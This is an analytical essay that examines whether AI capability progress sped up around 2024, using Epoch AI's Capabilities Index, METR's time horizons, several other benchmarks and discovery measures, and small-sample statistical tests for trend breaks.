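### How Epoch AI built its prediction band

Epoch AI drew a 90% prediction band around each trend line to show how surprising a new model's score is. If the trend continues, the next record-setting model should fall within the band nine times out of ten.

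The band allows for two kinds of uncertainty. One is that each model's ECI is an estimate. Epoch AI handled this with 500 bootstrap samples of the index, refitting the trend line in each. The other is that new models scatter around the line even when the trend is steady. Epoch AI combined the two in one formula for the probability that a model released at date t scores no more than a given ECI:

F(ECI | t) = (1/D) Σ F_ν((ECI − a_d − b_d·t) / s_d)

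The sum runs over all D = 500 samples. In sample d, the trend line has intercept a_d and slope b_d, and s_d measures how far records typically fall from the line. F_ν is the distribution function of Student's t, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal curve, which suits small samples. Its shape depends on ν, the degrees of freedom, which grow with the number of records. In effect, Epoch AI placed a bell curve around each of the 500 lines and averaged the curves. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that average.

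The band widens into the future because small differences in slope among the 500 lines become large differences in predicted score. It is probably still somewhat too narrow, because the formula has no separate term for the error from fitting a line to only 13 points, which a standard prediction interval includes.

| Release date | Trend | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
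| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| 12 November 2026 | 168.0 | 164.5–174.1 |
| 1 January 2027 | 170.0 | 166.2–176.4 |

The last model used in the fit was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026, very close to the trend. No other model set a record that summer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 two weeks later. By the start of September, the best score was almost three points below the trend line, or more than two months of progress.

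OpenAI then began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI scored it at 167, which was 1.7 points above the predicted 165.3 and well inside the band. The record had risen about 4.5 points in the 86 days since Claude Fable 5, faster than the trend, but part of that rise made up for the quiet summer.

The result agrees with the 14-point rate but is a weak test of it, because the band on that date is almost nine points wide. If progress after 9 June had slowed to half the trend rate, the line would have reached about 163.6 by GPT-6 Astra's release, compared with about 168.6 if progress had doubled in speed. Both values are inside the band, so one model released three months after the last record can hardly distinguish a slowdown from a speed-up. A model released in mid-November would have to score above 174 to be above the band.

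### Why scores from different editions do not match

GPT-6 Astra's score also comes from a later edition of the index than the band does. Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds a benchmark or a new model, so the scores of old models can change even if nobody has tested them again. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed, so new evidence about either one changes every other model's score instead. Epoch AI says it may revisit these two fixed scores.

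Most differences between the data used in the breakpoint analysis and the September 2026 data are small, but some are large enough to affect the list of records.

| Model | Breakpoint analysis | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |

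GPT-5.2 set no record in the older data because Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored two points higher. In the newer data, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead.

Revised data for Gemini 1.5 Pro are directly relevant to the break date. The breakpoint analysis had a single entry for the model, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3, which made it a record only weeks after the estimated break. The newer data list two versions, one from May 2024 at 127.2 and one from September 2024 at 132.7. The original entry thus seems to have combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

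With the May version's lower score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces it among the 17 records. Refitting the older scores with this substitution leaves the slopes at roughly 8 and 16 points a year, so the speed-up remains. The best break moves to around mid-May 2024, but its exact day has little meaning.

Scores can also move within weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Epoch AI's scores at the launch of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as 159 for that model and 161 for Claude Fable 5. In the 1 September data, they scored 161.6 and 162.5. Claude Opus 5's rise of more than two points is larger than the margin by which GPT-6 Astra beat the trend.

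Composite indices can also disagree about which model is ahead. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. According to The Decoder, that index put Claude Opus 5 one point ahead of Claude Fable 5, while Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5 higher. An analyst who fits a line to record-setting models would therefore include Claude Opus 5 when using the Artificial Analysis index but leave it out when using Epoch AI's.

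Changes between editions matter less for the ratio of two slopes from the same edition, because stretching the whole scale leaves that ratio unchanged. But uneven changes can alter it, such as when Llama 3-70B gained 3.5 points while GPT-4 gained 0.4. To check a new model against the trend properly, an analyst would have to take its score and the earlier records from the same edition and refit the line.

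## How much does the starting date change the answer?

A speed-up is the recent rate of progress divided by an earlier baseline rate, so a slow baseline makes the speed-up look larger. In both METR's and Epoch AI's data, hardly any model improved on GPT-4 for almost a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. A baseline that starts with GPT-4 consists largely of that slow period and leaves out the steep rise before it.

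### Two starting points for one trend

A calculation with only two models shows the size of the effect. The average doubling time between them is the number of days between their releases, divided by the number of doublings:

doubling time = days / log₂(h_end / h_start)

On METR's newer task suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. That makes 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Starting from that version shortens the period by 237 days but leaves the number of doublings almost unchanged, so the doubling time falls to 116 days.

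Both calculations use only the first and last models, so neither is a fitted trend. They end with the same model and score, but the second makes progress look 30% faster.

On the original suite, the same two starting points give 172 and 147 days. The gap is smaller because the November version did better on that suite, at 8.5 minutes. But the next version, from January 2024, fell back to 5.4 minutes, and starting from it gives 116 days. METR's correction of March 2026 matters less. Even if it shortened Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the newer suite's figures would rise only from 151 and 116 days to 159 and 122.

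### The year after GPT-4

GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, far ahead of its competitors. The best score from another developer in 2023 was 121.1, by Anthropic's Claude Instant in August. OpenAI's next two versions of GPT-4 also scored below the original, at 121.9 and 126.0. Claude 3 Opus took the record in February 2024 with 126.5.

Meanwhile, other developers were catching up quickly. The best score outside OpenAI in May 2023 was 114.7, by Google's PaLM 2-L. Nine months later, Claude 3 Opus beat it by almost 12 points. That is about 15 points a year, as fast as the overall record has risen since. Catching up is probably easier than leading, so this rate doesn't measure progress at the frontier. But it suggests that the record stood still because OpenAI had reached it early rather than because the whole field had stalled.

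Epoch AI's older, extended data show how the flat year affects a baseline. The ECI record rose by 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, by 0.8 in the year to Claude 3 Opus, and then by about 16 points a year up to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The table compares that last rate with three possible baselines, all ending at Claude 3 Opus. These are again endpoint figures.

| Baseline starts with | ECI | Points a year in the baseline | Later rate as a multiple |
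|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 104.0 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 0.8 | 20 |

Nobody reports a twentyfold speed-up, because a fitted line also uses the models in between and a sensible analyst would not end a baseline there. But the starting date helps explain why Epoch AI's earlier rate is about 8 points a year in its breakpoint analysis and 6 in its comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. The first baseline includes the climb from Gopher to GPT-4, while the second starts at GPT-4.

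The 6-point baseline also excludes reasoning models and runs until February 2025, so it includes the faster gains of 2024. If it had ended in spring 2024, its rate would have been far below 6.

### Why one analysis finds 40% and another a doubling

Epoch AI looked for a break in METR's data and found that progress sped up by 40% from October 2024, while METR's own doubling times on the newer task suite imply that the rate more than doubled. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI used the original suite, on which METR's figures also show a smaller change.

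The measured speedup also depends on the break date. METR's recent period begins in January 2024. By October, the record horizon on the original suite had risen from 8.6 to 22 minutes, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. METR counts that rise as recent progress, while Epoch AI's fit counts it in the earlier period, which makes the baseline trend faster.

The baseline in Epoch AI's fit starts with GPT-2. To isolate the effect of that starting point, one can refit two joined lines to the record-setting models in Epoch AI's table, keeping the break in mid-October 2024 and changing only how far back the data goes.

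| Early data | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-2, with Epoch AI's dates | 200 days | 137 days | 45% |
| From GPT-2, with other dates for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 | 213 days | 129 days | 65% |
| From GPT-4 | 234 days | 131 days | 79% |

The speed-up in the first row is close to the 40% Epoch AI published. Dropping GPT-2 and GPT-3 raises it to 79%, with the same suite, break date and later models.

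The middle row uses dates from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original data. It dates GPT-2 to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the model, while Epoch AI uses November 2019, when OpenAI released the largest version. The page dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, while Epoch AI uses September 2023, the date of the specific version tested. That is later than GPT-4's date, so GPT-3.5 cannot be a record in Epoch AI's table. Both conventions are defensible, and the choice between them changes the speed-up by 20 percentage points.

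These differences don't account for everything. A single line through the records since January 2024 in Epoch AI's table gives a doubling time of about 138 days, whereas METR reports 109 days on the same suite. The two groups probably also count different models as records. For example, Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4o under its November 2024 version, when its score of 9.2 minutes was far below the record. The same score would have narrowly set a record at the model's original release in May, and including it at that date lowers the doubling time from 138 days to about 130.

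Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used METR's newer suite, compared progress with a trend from 2023 onward, and fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the three measures that showed a speed-up, including METR's, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The 40% and the doubling are compatible because they come from comparing recent progress with different earlier periods, on different sets of tasks.

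### The choice of end date

Over a long period, the choice of last model matters less than the choice of first. On the newer suite, the doubling time measured from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is 104 days if the series ends with o3, 109 with GPT-5, 116 with Opus 4.5 and 108 with Opus 4.6. The ECI growth rate varies even less. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, the record rose by 15.4 points a year up to Gemini 3 Pro and by 15.8 up to Claude Fable 5. Ending with GPT-6 Astra gives 15.7, based on the score of 166 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which is one point below another figure Epoch AI has published for the model.

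Short periods are much more fragile. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 158 days. Ending two and a half months later, with Opus 4.6, gives 115 days. (The horizons of o3 and Opus 4.5 predate METR's March correction, so this comparison is rough.)

The estimate for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on a few tasks. METR recalculated horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If o3's horizon stayed the same, the doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.6 would rise from 115 days to about 160, and the apparent burst at the end would disappear.

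Nearly all of the drop came from the five machine learning problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

### Was 2024 a return to an older trend?

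If GPT-4 arrived ahead of the trend and the record then stalled until other developers caught up, some of the fast growth in 2024 may only have been a return to the earlier trend. A line fitted from the end of that stall would make the recovery look like a speed-up. If this explanation is right, later models should return to the line that connects the pre-2023 models with GPT-4, and then stay on it.

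On METR's original suite, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2.4 seconds and GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. The next table extends the line through those two models, once for each of GPT-2's two release dates.

| Model | Measured horizon | Line with GPT-2 in February 2019 | Line with GPT-2 in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 6 min | 17 min | 22 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 19 min | 25 min | 35 min |
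| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 min | 57 min | 94 min |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 min | 67 min | 115 min |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 min | 97 min | 181 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 min | 139 min | 280 min |

With the February date, the argument is about half right. Models had returned to the trend line by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but then rose above it, and Opus 4.5 had twice the predicted horizon. From the end of February 2024 to November 2025, the record doubled about two more times than the line predicts, and only one of those extra doublings was needed to close the gap.

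With the November starting date, the whole speed-up could be models returning to the trend line after falling below it. They stayed below it until Opus 4.5, which was almost exactly on it.

Neither column deserves much weight, because METR has only three models from before GPT-4 and the interval for GPT-2 runs from nearly zero to about eight seconds. With a baseline that ends at GPT-4, a GPT-2 horizon of 0.5 seconds would mean a doubling every 159 days, and a horizon of 3 seconds would mean one every 220 days. One of the time horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), argues that this difference hardly matters because the slope of the overall trend comes out much the same, which is reasonable for a line through six years of models but not for the shorter baseline.

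Drawing the line through GPT-4 also favours the argument for a return to trend, since GPT-4 was itself a leap. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, the horizon doubled about every 287 days. In the following year, up to GPT-4, it doubled about every 115 days, roughly as fast as at any time since. Extending the slower trend from 2022 would have given a horizon of about 16 minutes for November 2025. Measured against that trend, progress sped up with GPT-4, paused, and sped up again, which doesn't look like a return to trend.

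The ECI gives the argument less support. If the record had kept rising after GPT-4 at the previous year's rate of 7.2 points a year, it would have reached 136.6 by 12 September 2024. That day OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.4 in the same edition of the index. Recovery from the pause can therefore explain the gains up to the first reasoning models. But over the next 14 months the record rose at almost 15 points a year, about twice the rate before the pause.

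The ECI has even less early data than METR. All four of its pre-2023 records fall within about three months, in which the index rose by almost 15 points, so they are almost no help in estimating a yearly rate. The only other early evidence is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. If its true score was 111, the index rose by about 15 points in the year before GPT-4, and the pace since late 2024 would not be new. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the index moved to a Bayesian model in November 2026, so these scores may have been revised since. Even if the new method describes the uncertainty in the early scores better, the index would still include few early models.

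## Do other measures show the same speed-up?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both rose faster after 2024, but largely the same models set the records on them, and both draw heavily on programming and mathematics. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran the same test on these two measures, an index of mathematics and an index of unusual machine learning problems, and found a speed-up in three of the four. Other groups have measured progress in cybersecurity, office work and scientific discovery, but few of their series start early enough before the first reasoning models to show whether the rate changed.

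### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI added an older score for GPT-3.5 to the ECI series so that it starts in March 2022. For METR's measure, Epoch AI used the logarithm of the 50% time horizon on the newer task suite.

Epoch AI built the mathematics index by applying the ECI's formula to results on single questions instead of whole benchmarks. The questions come from MATH Level 5 (difficult contest problems), a mock version of the AIME (an American high-school contest), FrontierMath and MathArena (problems from recent contests).

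The fourth measure is an index of results on WeirdML V2. In one WeirdML task, the model receives 1,000 sets of 512 points and must write a program that learns which of five shapes is hidden among the noise in each. The program has two minutes to run. Guessing would score about 20%, so Epoch AI rescaled the accuracies:

adjusted accuracy = max(0, (raw − guessing) / (ceiling − guessing))

With a ceiling of 100%, a raw accuracy of 60% on this task becomes 50%.

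Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. In the table, y is the capability score and t is the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for each kind of model | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with a breakpoint | BIC decides whether to include the break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | The rate rises more and more slowly |
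| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The rate rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | The rate doubles at regular intervals |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For METR's measure, y is already a logarithm, so all the upward-bending curves mean superexponential growth.

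Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only the record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series, one that carried each record forward until a new model beat it and one that drew a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line version keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

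Epoch AI compared the curves by how well each would have forecast later models. It fitted every curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the errors on what came next, added one more observation and repeated this. A flexible curve that fits noise does badly on this test, because the noise in the next few models is different. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. It also measured errors on the next model alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

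Small changes in the data could alter the ranking, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out single observations or blocks of 10% of the daily data. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

### A speed-up on three of the four

On the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI considers this strong evidence against a single linear trend since 2023, and the broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

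But on each measure several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. A pair of lines and a smooth curve can make almost the same forecast over six months, but their forecasts over five years differ enormously, especially if the curve is hyperbolic. The test is therefore much better at showing that progress sped up than what form the speed-up took.

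On WeirdML V2, by contrast, a single line forecast best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

Epoch AI's other explanation is a lack of data. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could be hard to detect. The forecasting test on this measure starts in January 2025, after o1-preview and o1 had come out. The tests on METR's measure and the ECI start in January 2024 and June 2024, so those test periods include the arrival of reasoning models.

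*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's author, gives a separate estimate. Timing people would have cost too much, so it uses four language models' predictions of how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on each of the 17 tasks. With those times, the 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8). The predicted times are probably too long. On three tasks the author's own guesses were three to eight times shorter, and calibrating to them gives a doubling time of 5.7 months.

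*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports no kink in 2024, but it had only a couple of models from before then. It estimates o1-preview's horizon at 6.2 hours in September 2024. A rough comparison of individual models suggests that the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months from GPT-4's June 2023 version to o1-preview, and about every 6.5 months from o1-preview to Opus 4.6. The earlier pace would be as slow as the later one only if GPT-4's horizon were about 75 minutes, three times the estimate.

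If anything, progress on WeirdML slowed after the first reasoning model. But o1-preview is a reasoning model, so the early period of fast progress may include a one-time jump like the one Epoch AI found elsewhere. The WeirdML results are therefore stronger evidence against a steeper slope for reasoning models than against a jump.

### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons, at an 80% success rate, on tasks that require a model to find and exploit security weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 8 months in the November 2025 estimate and 4.7 months in the February 2026 estimate.

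These are successive estimates, each made with the models available at the time, rather than a comparison of progress before and after reasoning models arrived. AISI calculated the 4.7-month figure for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, so it can't show whether they improved faster than their predecessors. AISI's calculation gives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months when applied to METR's 80% horizons for models from o1-preview onwards.

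The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It depends more on the tasks, because only six of them take eight hours or more, and AISI timed experts on little more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. This makes old and new models easier to compare, but recent models benefit most from a higher limit, so the trend might be steeper without one. AISI cannot measure that trend on these tasks, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

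### Time horizons outside METR's suite

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks with less precise data. METR took nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long each task would take a person. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher timed himself and got 24 of 28 right. METR then fitted its usual success curve, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice questions. If only an overall score was public, METR assumed that success fell with task length about as steeply as on its own suite.

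On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons on mock AIME problems doubled about every three months, near the fast end of that range. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web page, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind the others, but grew at a similar rate.

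Self-driving improved much more slowly, with the 50% horizon of Tesla's system doubling about every 20 months. METR calculated this horizon from the average driving time between disengagements, when the car stops driving itself. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance is one half when t = k·ln 2, so the 50% horizon is k·ln 2 minutes. Tesla's software is not one of the language models behind the other trends, so its slow progress is not evidence about reasoning models.

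Some tasks have no useful time horizon. When METR looked at questions about videos, models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, so the length at which they would fail half the time was far beyond any in the data.

METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain where it could estimate a trend, which makes it unlikely that the fast recent pace on METR's own suite is peculiar to that suite. But METR estimated one doubling time per domain and did not compare the periods before and after reasoning models. Some of the series could not support that comparison. The LiveCodeBench programming data, for example, begin only in 2024, with Claude 3 Haiku.

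The choice of benchmarks may also favour areas where progress is fast. Nearly all of the benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning. METR also notes that benchmark designers may choose areas where they expect progress soon.

### Has the rate of discovery changed?

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, uses public records of new results in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms instead of test scores, and looks for changes in slope. It highlights January 2026 as the date when AI might begin to have a visible effect, so it mostly tests for a later speed-up than the one in 2024. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

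The increase in reported security vulnerabilities is dramatic. The last column compares the 2026 rate, scaled up to a full year, with 2025.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Marked as AI-assisted in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 | 2.8 times |
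| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 | 2.5 times |

Reports of vulnerabilities can increase faster than models improve. Companies have spent heavily on searching for vulnerabilities, and 22 of the 36 in cURL were of low severity. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers often exploit a vulnerability months after its disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

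METR thinks progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but that the change is hard to measure. Preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but this is weak evidence of how many contain important results. Of 101 open problems on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, researchers resolved 13 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In 2026 there were at least two more full solutions and one partial solution, and AI contributed to two of the three. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, by contrast, most of the 17 solutions came by 2010, and none involved AI.

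The only sign of a change in 2024 comes from the problems posed by Paul Erdős, which researchers solved at a higher rate that year and again in 2026. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited for it, although the maintainer of the problem list warns against this. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 increase and does not know whether AI contributed.

For algorithms, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and tests of every development version show no sign of a change, which is good evidence against a speed-up. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, has one major release a year, and the series ends in 2025, so it cannot show an effect of AI in 2026. The record for compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia has not improved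 since October 2023, and METR calls that series too sparse to judge.

Discovery rates also depend on how many people use AI, how much they spend on it and whether they publish what they find. An AI company might keep a more efficient training method secret, for example. Discovery rates could therefore stay flat even if models improved quickly. Research papers are also hard to interpret. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers since late 2022 do not contain more figures, tables or theorems than earlier ones, and that errors in mathematical theorems have not become less common.

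### Work that people have to judge

Most office work has no answer key. The largest study of such work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group. The researchers gave 41 models more than 12,000 examples of tasks from a US government database of occupations. The tasks were at least partly text-based, and the prompt contained all the information needed. Workers with relevant experience rated each response from 1 to 9, with 7 or higher meaning that a manager would accept it without edits.

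On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Expressed as a time horizon, this progress is a doubling every 2.7 months (about 82 days), which is faster than METR's 89 days.

Mertens and colleagues rightly prefer the success rates, because success in their data hardly depends on task length. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by only 0.27. Doubling the length therefore lowers them by 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.08. When the success rate is around 60%, that is two percentage points, so a gain of two points is enough to double the measured time horizon.

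On METR's tasks, the curve is four times as steep, with a slope of 1.08. With that slope, the same improvement in log-odds would give a doubling time of about 11 months. The 2.7-month figure therefore reflects the flat curve more than the speed of progress, and it isn't directly comparable with METR's doubling times.

The MIT trend also begins around the time of Epoch AI's estimated break. It includes only a few months before o1-preview, so it cannot show whether progress was slower earlier. Quarterly estimates follow the straight trend reasonably well and show no obvious change when reasoning models arrived, but the two quarters before then are a poor baseline.

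A similar problem affects OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers work from 44 occupations. OpenAI found that the best models' performance improved roughly linearly. But *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027* fits a trend for record-setting models to only three data points, which are too few to usefully test for a break.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automatic and human judgement of the same work. METR took code that five models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check whether a code change fixes a known problem. Four maintainers of the projects then reviewed the changes that passed, along with the original human changes, without knowing which came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had merged, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%.

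After this correction, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower with human review than with automatic tests, and they rose by 9.6 points a year less (standard error 5.5). With record-setting models alone, that difference in yearly improvement shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, scores from the maintainers' reviews rose faster than the automatic ones. METR treats the difference in speed as only weak evidence.

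Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a stronger conclusion from the same data, that models had not become better programmers for more than a year. The author fitted several trends to the maintainers' decisions and found that a constant acceptance rate fitted better than a rising line. The Brier score, which is lower for a better fit, was 0.0100 for the constant and 0.0129 for the line.

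Five models are too few to support that claim. Each attempted 95 tasks, so a corrected acceptance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Models could have improved by several points a year without making a rising line fit better. Only one of the five, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came before the first reasoning models, so these data can't show whether progress sped up in 2024 under either kind of judgement.

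### Is the speed-up confined to coding and mathematics?

Epoch AI cautions that its three positive results come mainly from programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on both fields, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can usually check the answers. Epoch AI says progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

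That caution is justified, but it is far from evidence that the speed-up was limited to checkable work. Such evidence would have to include a measure of hard-to-check work on which the rate of progress stayed the same through 2024. The human-judged measures above have too little data from before o1-preview to show whether the rate changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also leaves the question open, and calls for more tests, in areas such as legal and scientific reasoning, of how far reasoning techniques generalise.

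Automatic checking alone also does not explain which measures sped up. WeirdML consists of programming tasks that a computer scores, yet it is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up. If Epoch AI's explanation about training is correct, checkable answers make fast progress possible, but companies still have to train models for that kind of task. Which tasks show a speed-up would then depend on the companies' priorities, and could change when they start to train for something new.

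In a fair test, people would grade work from 2023 and early 2024 models alongside work from newer models, on the same tasks and without knowing which model produced which work. Researchers may not have long to do this, because companies withdraw their old models.

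## How strong is the statistical case for a break?

Every estimate of a speed-up in 2024 is based on a small number of models. Epoch AI's break in the ECI depends on 17 record-setting models, and METR's trend on its newer suite depends on 11. With so few points, a standard test can easily overstate what the data show. Epoch AI's fit is the easiest to check because the scores behind it are public. The calculations below that use these scores refit the same 17 records independently of Epoch AI, and they reproduce its AIC values of 48.8 for one straight line and 43.6 for two joined lines.

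### Four parameters and 17 points

AIC starts from the residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared gaps between the scores and the fitted line. For n records and k fitted parameters, the formula is

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

The 2k is the penalty for flexibility, and it is large enough only when n is much bigger than k. For small samples, statisticians add a further penalty of

2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

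With 17 records, the small-sample correction to AIC adds 0.9 for the straight line, which has two parameters, and 3.3 for the joined lines, which have four. This shrinks the gap in AIC from 5.2 to about 2.7 and lowers the evidence ratio in favour of a break from 13.5 to about 4.

Many statisticians also count the size of the scatter around the line as a parameter, since it too has to be estimated from the data. This adds the same amount to both plain AIC scores, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With the correction, though, it lowers the evidence ratio to about 2, which still favors the joined lines, but only weakly.

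Epoch AI did not compare the joined lines with a smooth curve, such as a quadratic, in which the rate rises without a break.

| Curve through the 17 records | RSS | AIC | Corrected AIC | Corrected AIC, counting the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 237 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 52.6 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Two joined lines | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 |

The joined lines have the lowest score in every column. After the correction, however, their evidence ratio over the quadratic is only 1.6, or 1.2 if the scatter counts as a parameter, which is close to a tie. In the quadratic, the rate rises gradually from about 6 points a year in December 2021 to about 16 in November 2025. Progress speeds up in both fits, but only the joined lines include an abrupt change in the spring of 2024.

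### Choosing the date from the data

A more traditional test compares the two RSS values directly. They differ by a factor of about 1.7, which also follows from the published AIC values: without the penalties the gap is 9.2, and e^(9.2/17) is 1.7. If someone had named 8 April 2024 in advance, the joined lines would need only one more parameter than the straight line, the change in slope. The usual F statistic for that parameter is

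F = (237 − 138) / (138/14) ≈ 10

The 14 is the number of records minus the three parameters in the larger model. If the rate had been constant and the errors met the test's assumptions, F would exceed 4.6 one time in 20 and reach 10 about seven times in a thousand.

But nobody chose the break date in advance. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and kept the one that fitted best, which is also the one with the largest F. Random scatter nearly always makes the slope appear to change somewhere, and a search will find that place. The ordinary theory of the F test does not apply here, because if the rate never changed, there is no true break date to find. The statistician Robert Davies showed in 1987 how to bound the chance of a false alarm in such problems. The econometrician Donald Andrews derived thresholds for break tests in 1993 and corrected part of his table in *Tests for Parameter Instability and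 Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003). When only one coefficient may change and the first and last tenth of the data are excluded, his threshold at the 5% level is roughly 9.

Moving the break by a day barely changes the lines, so the search amounts to fewer than 5,000 separate tests. A Davies-type bound, adapted to a small sample and to the release dates of these 17 models, raises the threshold for F from 4.6 to about 8.4. The chance of getting an F of 10 or more under a constant rate rises from 0.7% to about 3%. Epoch AI's break still passes the conventional test, but narrowly.

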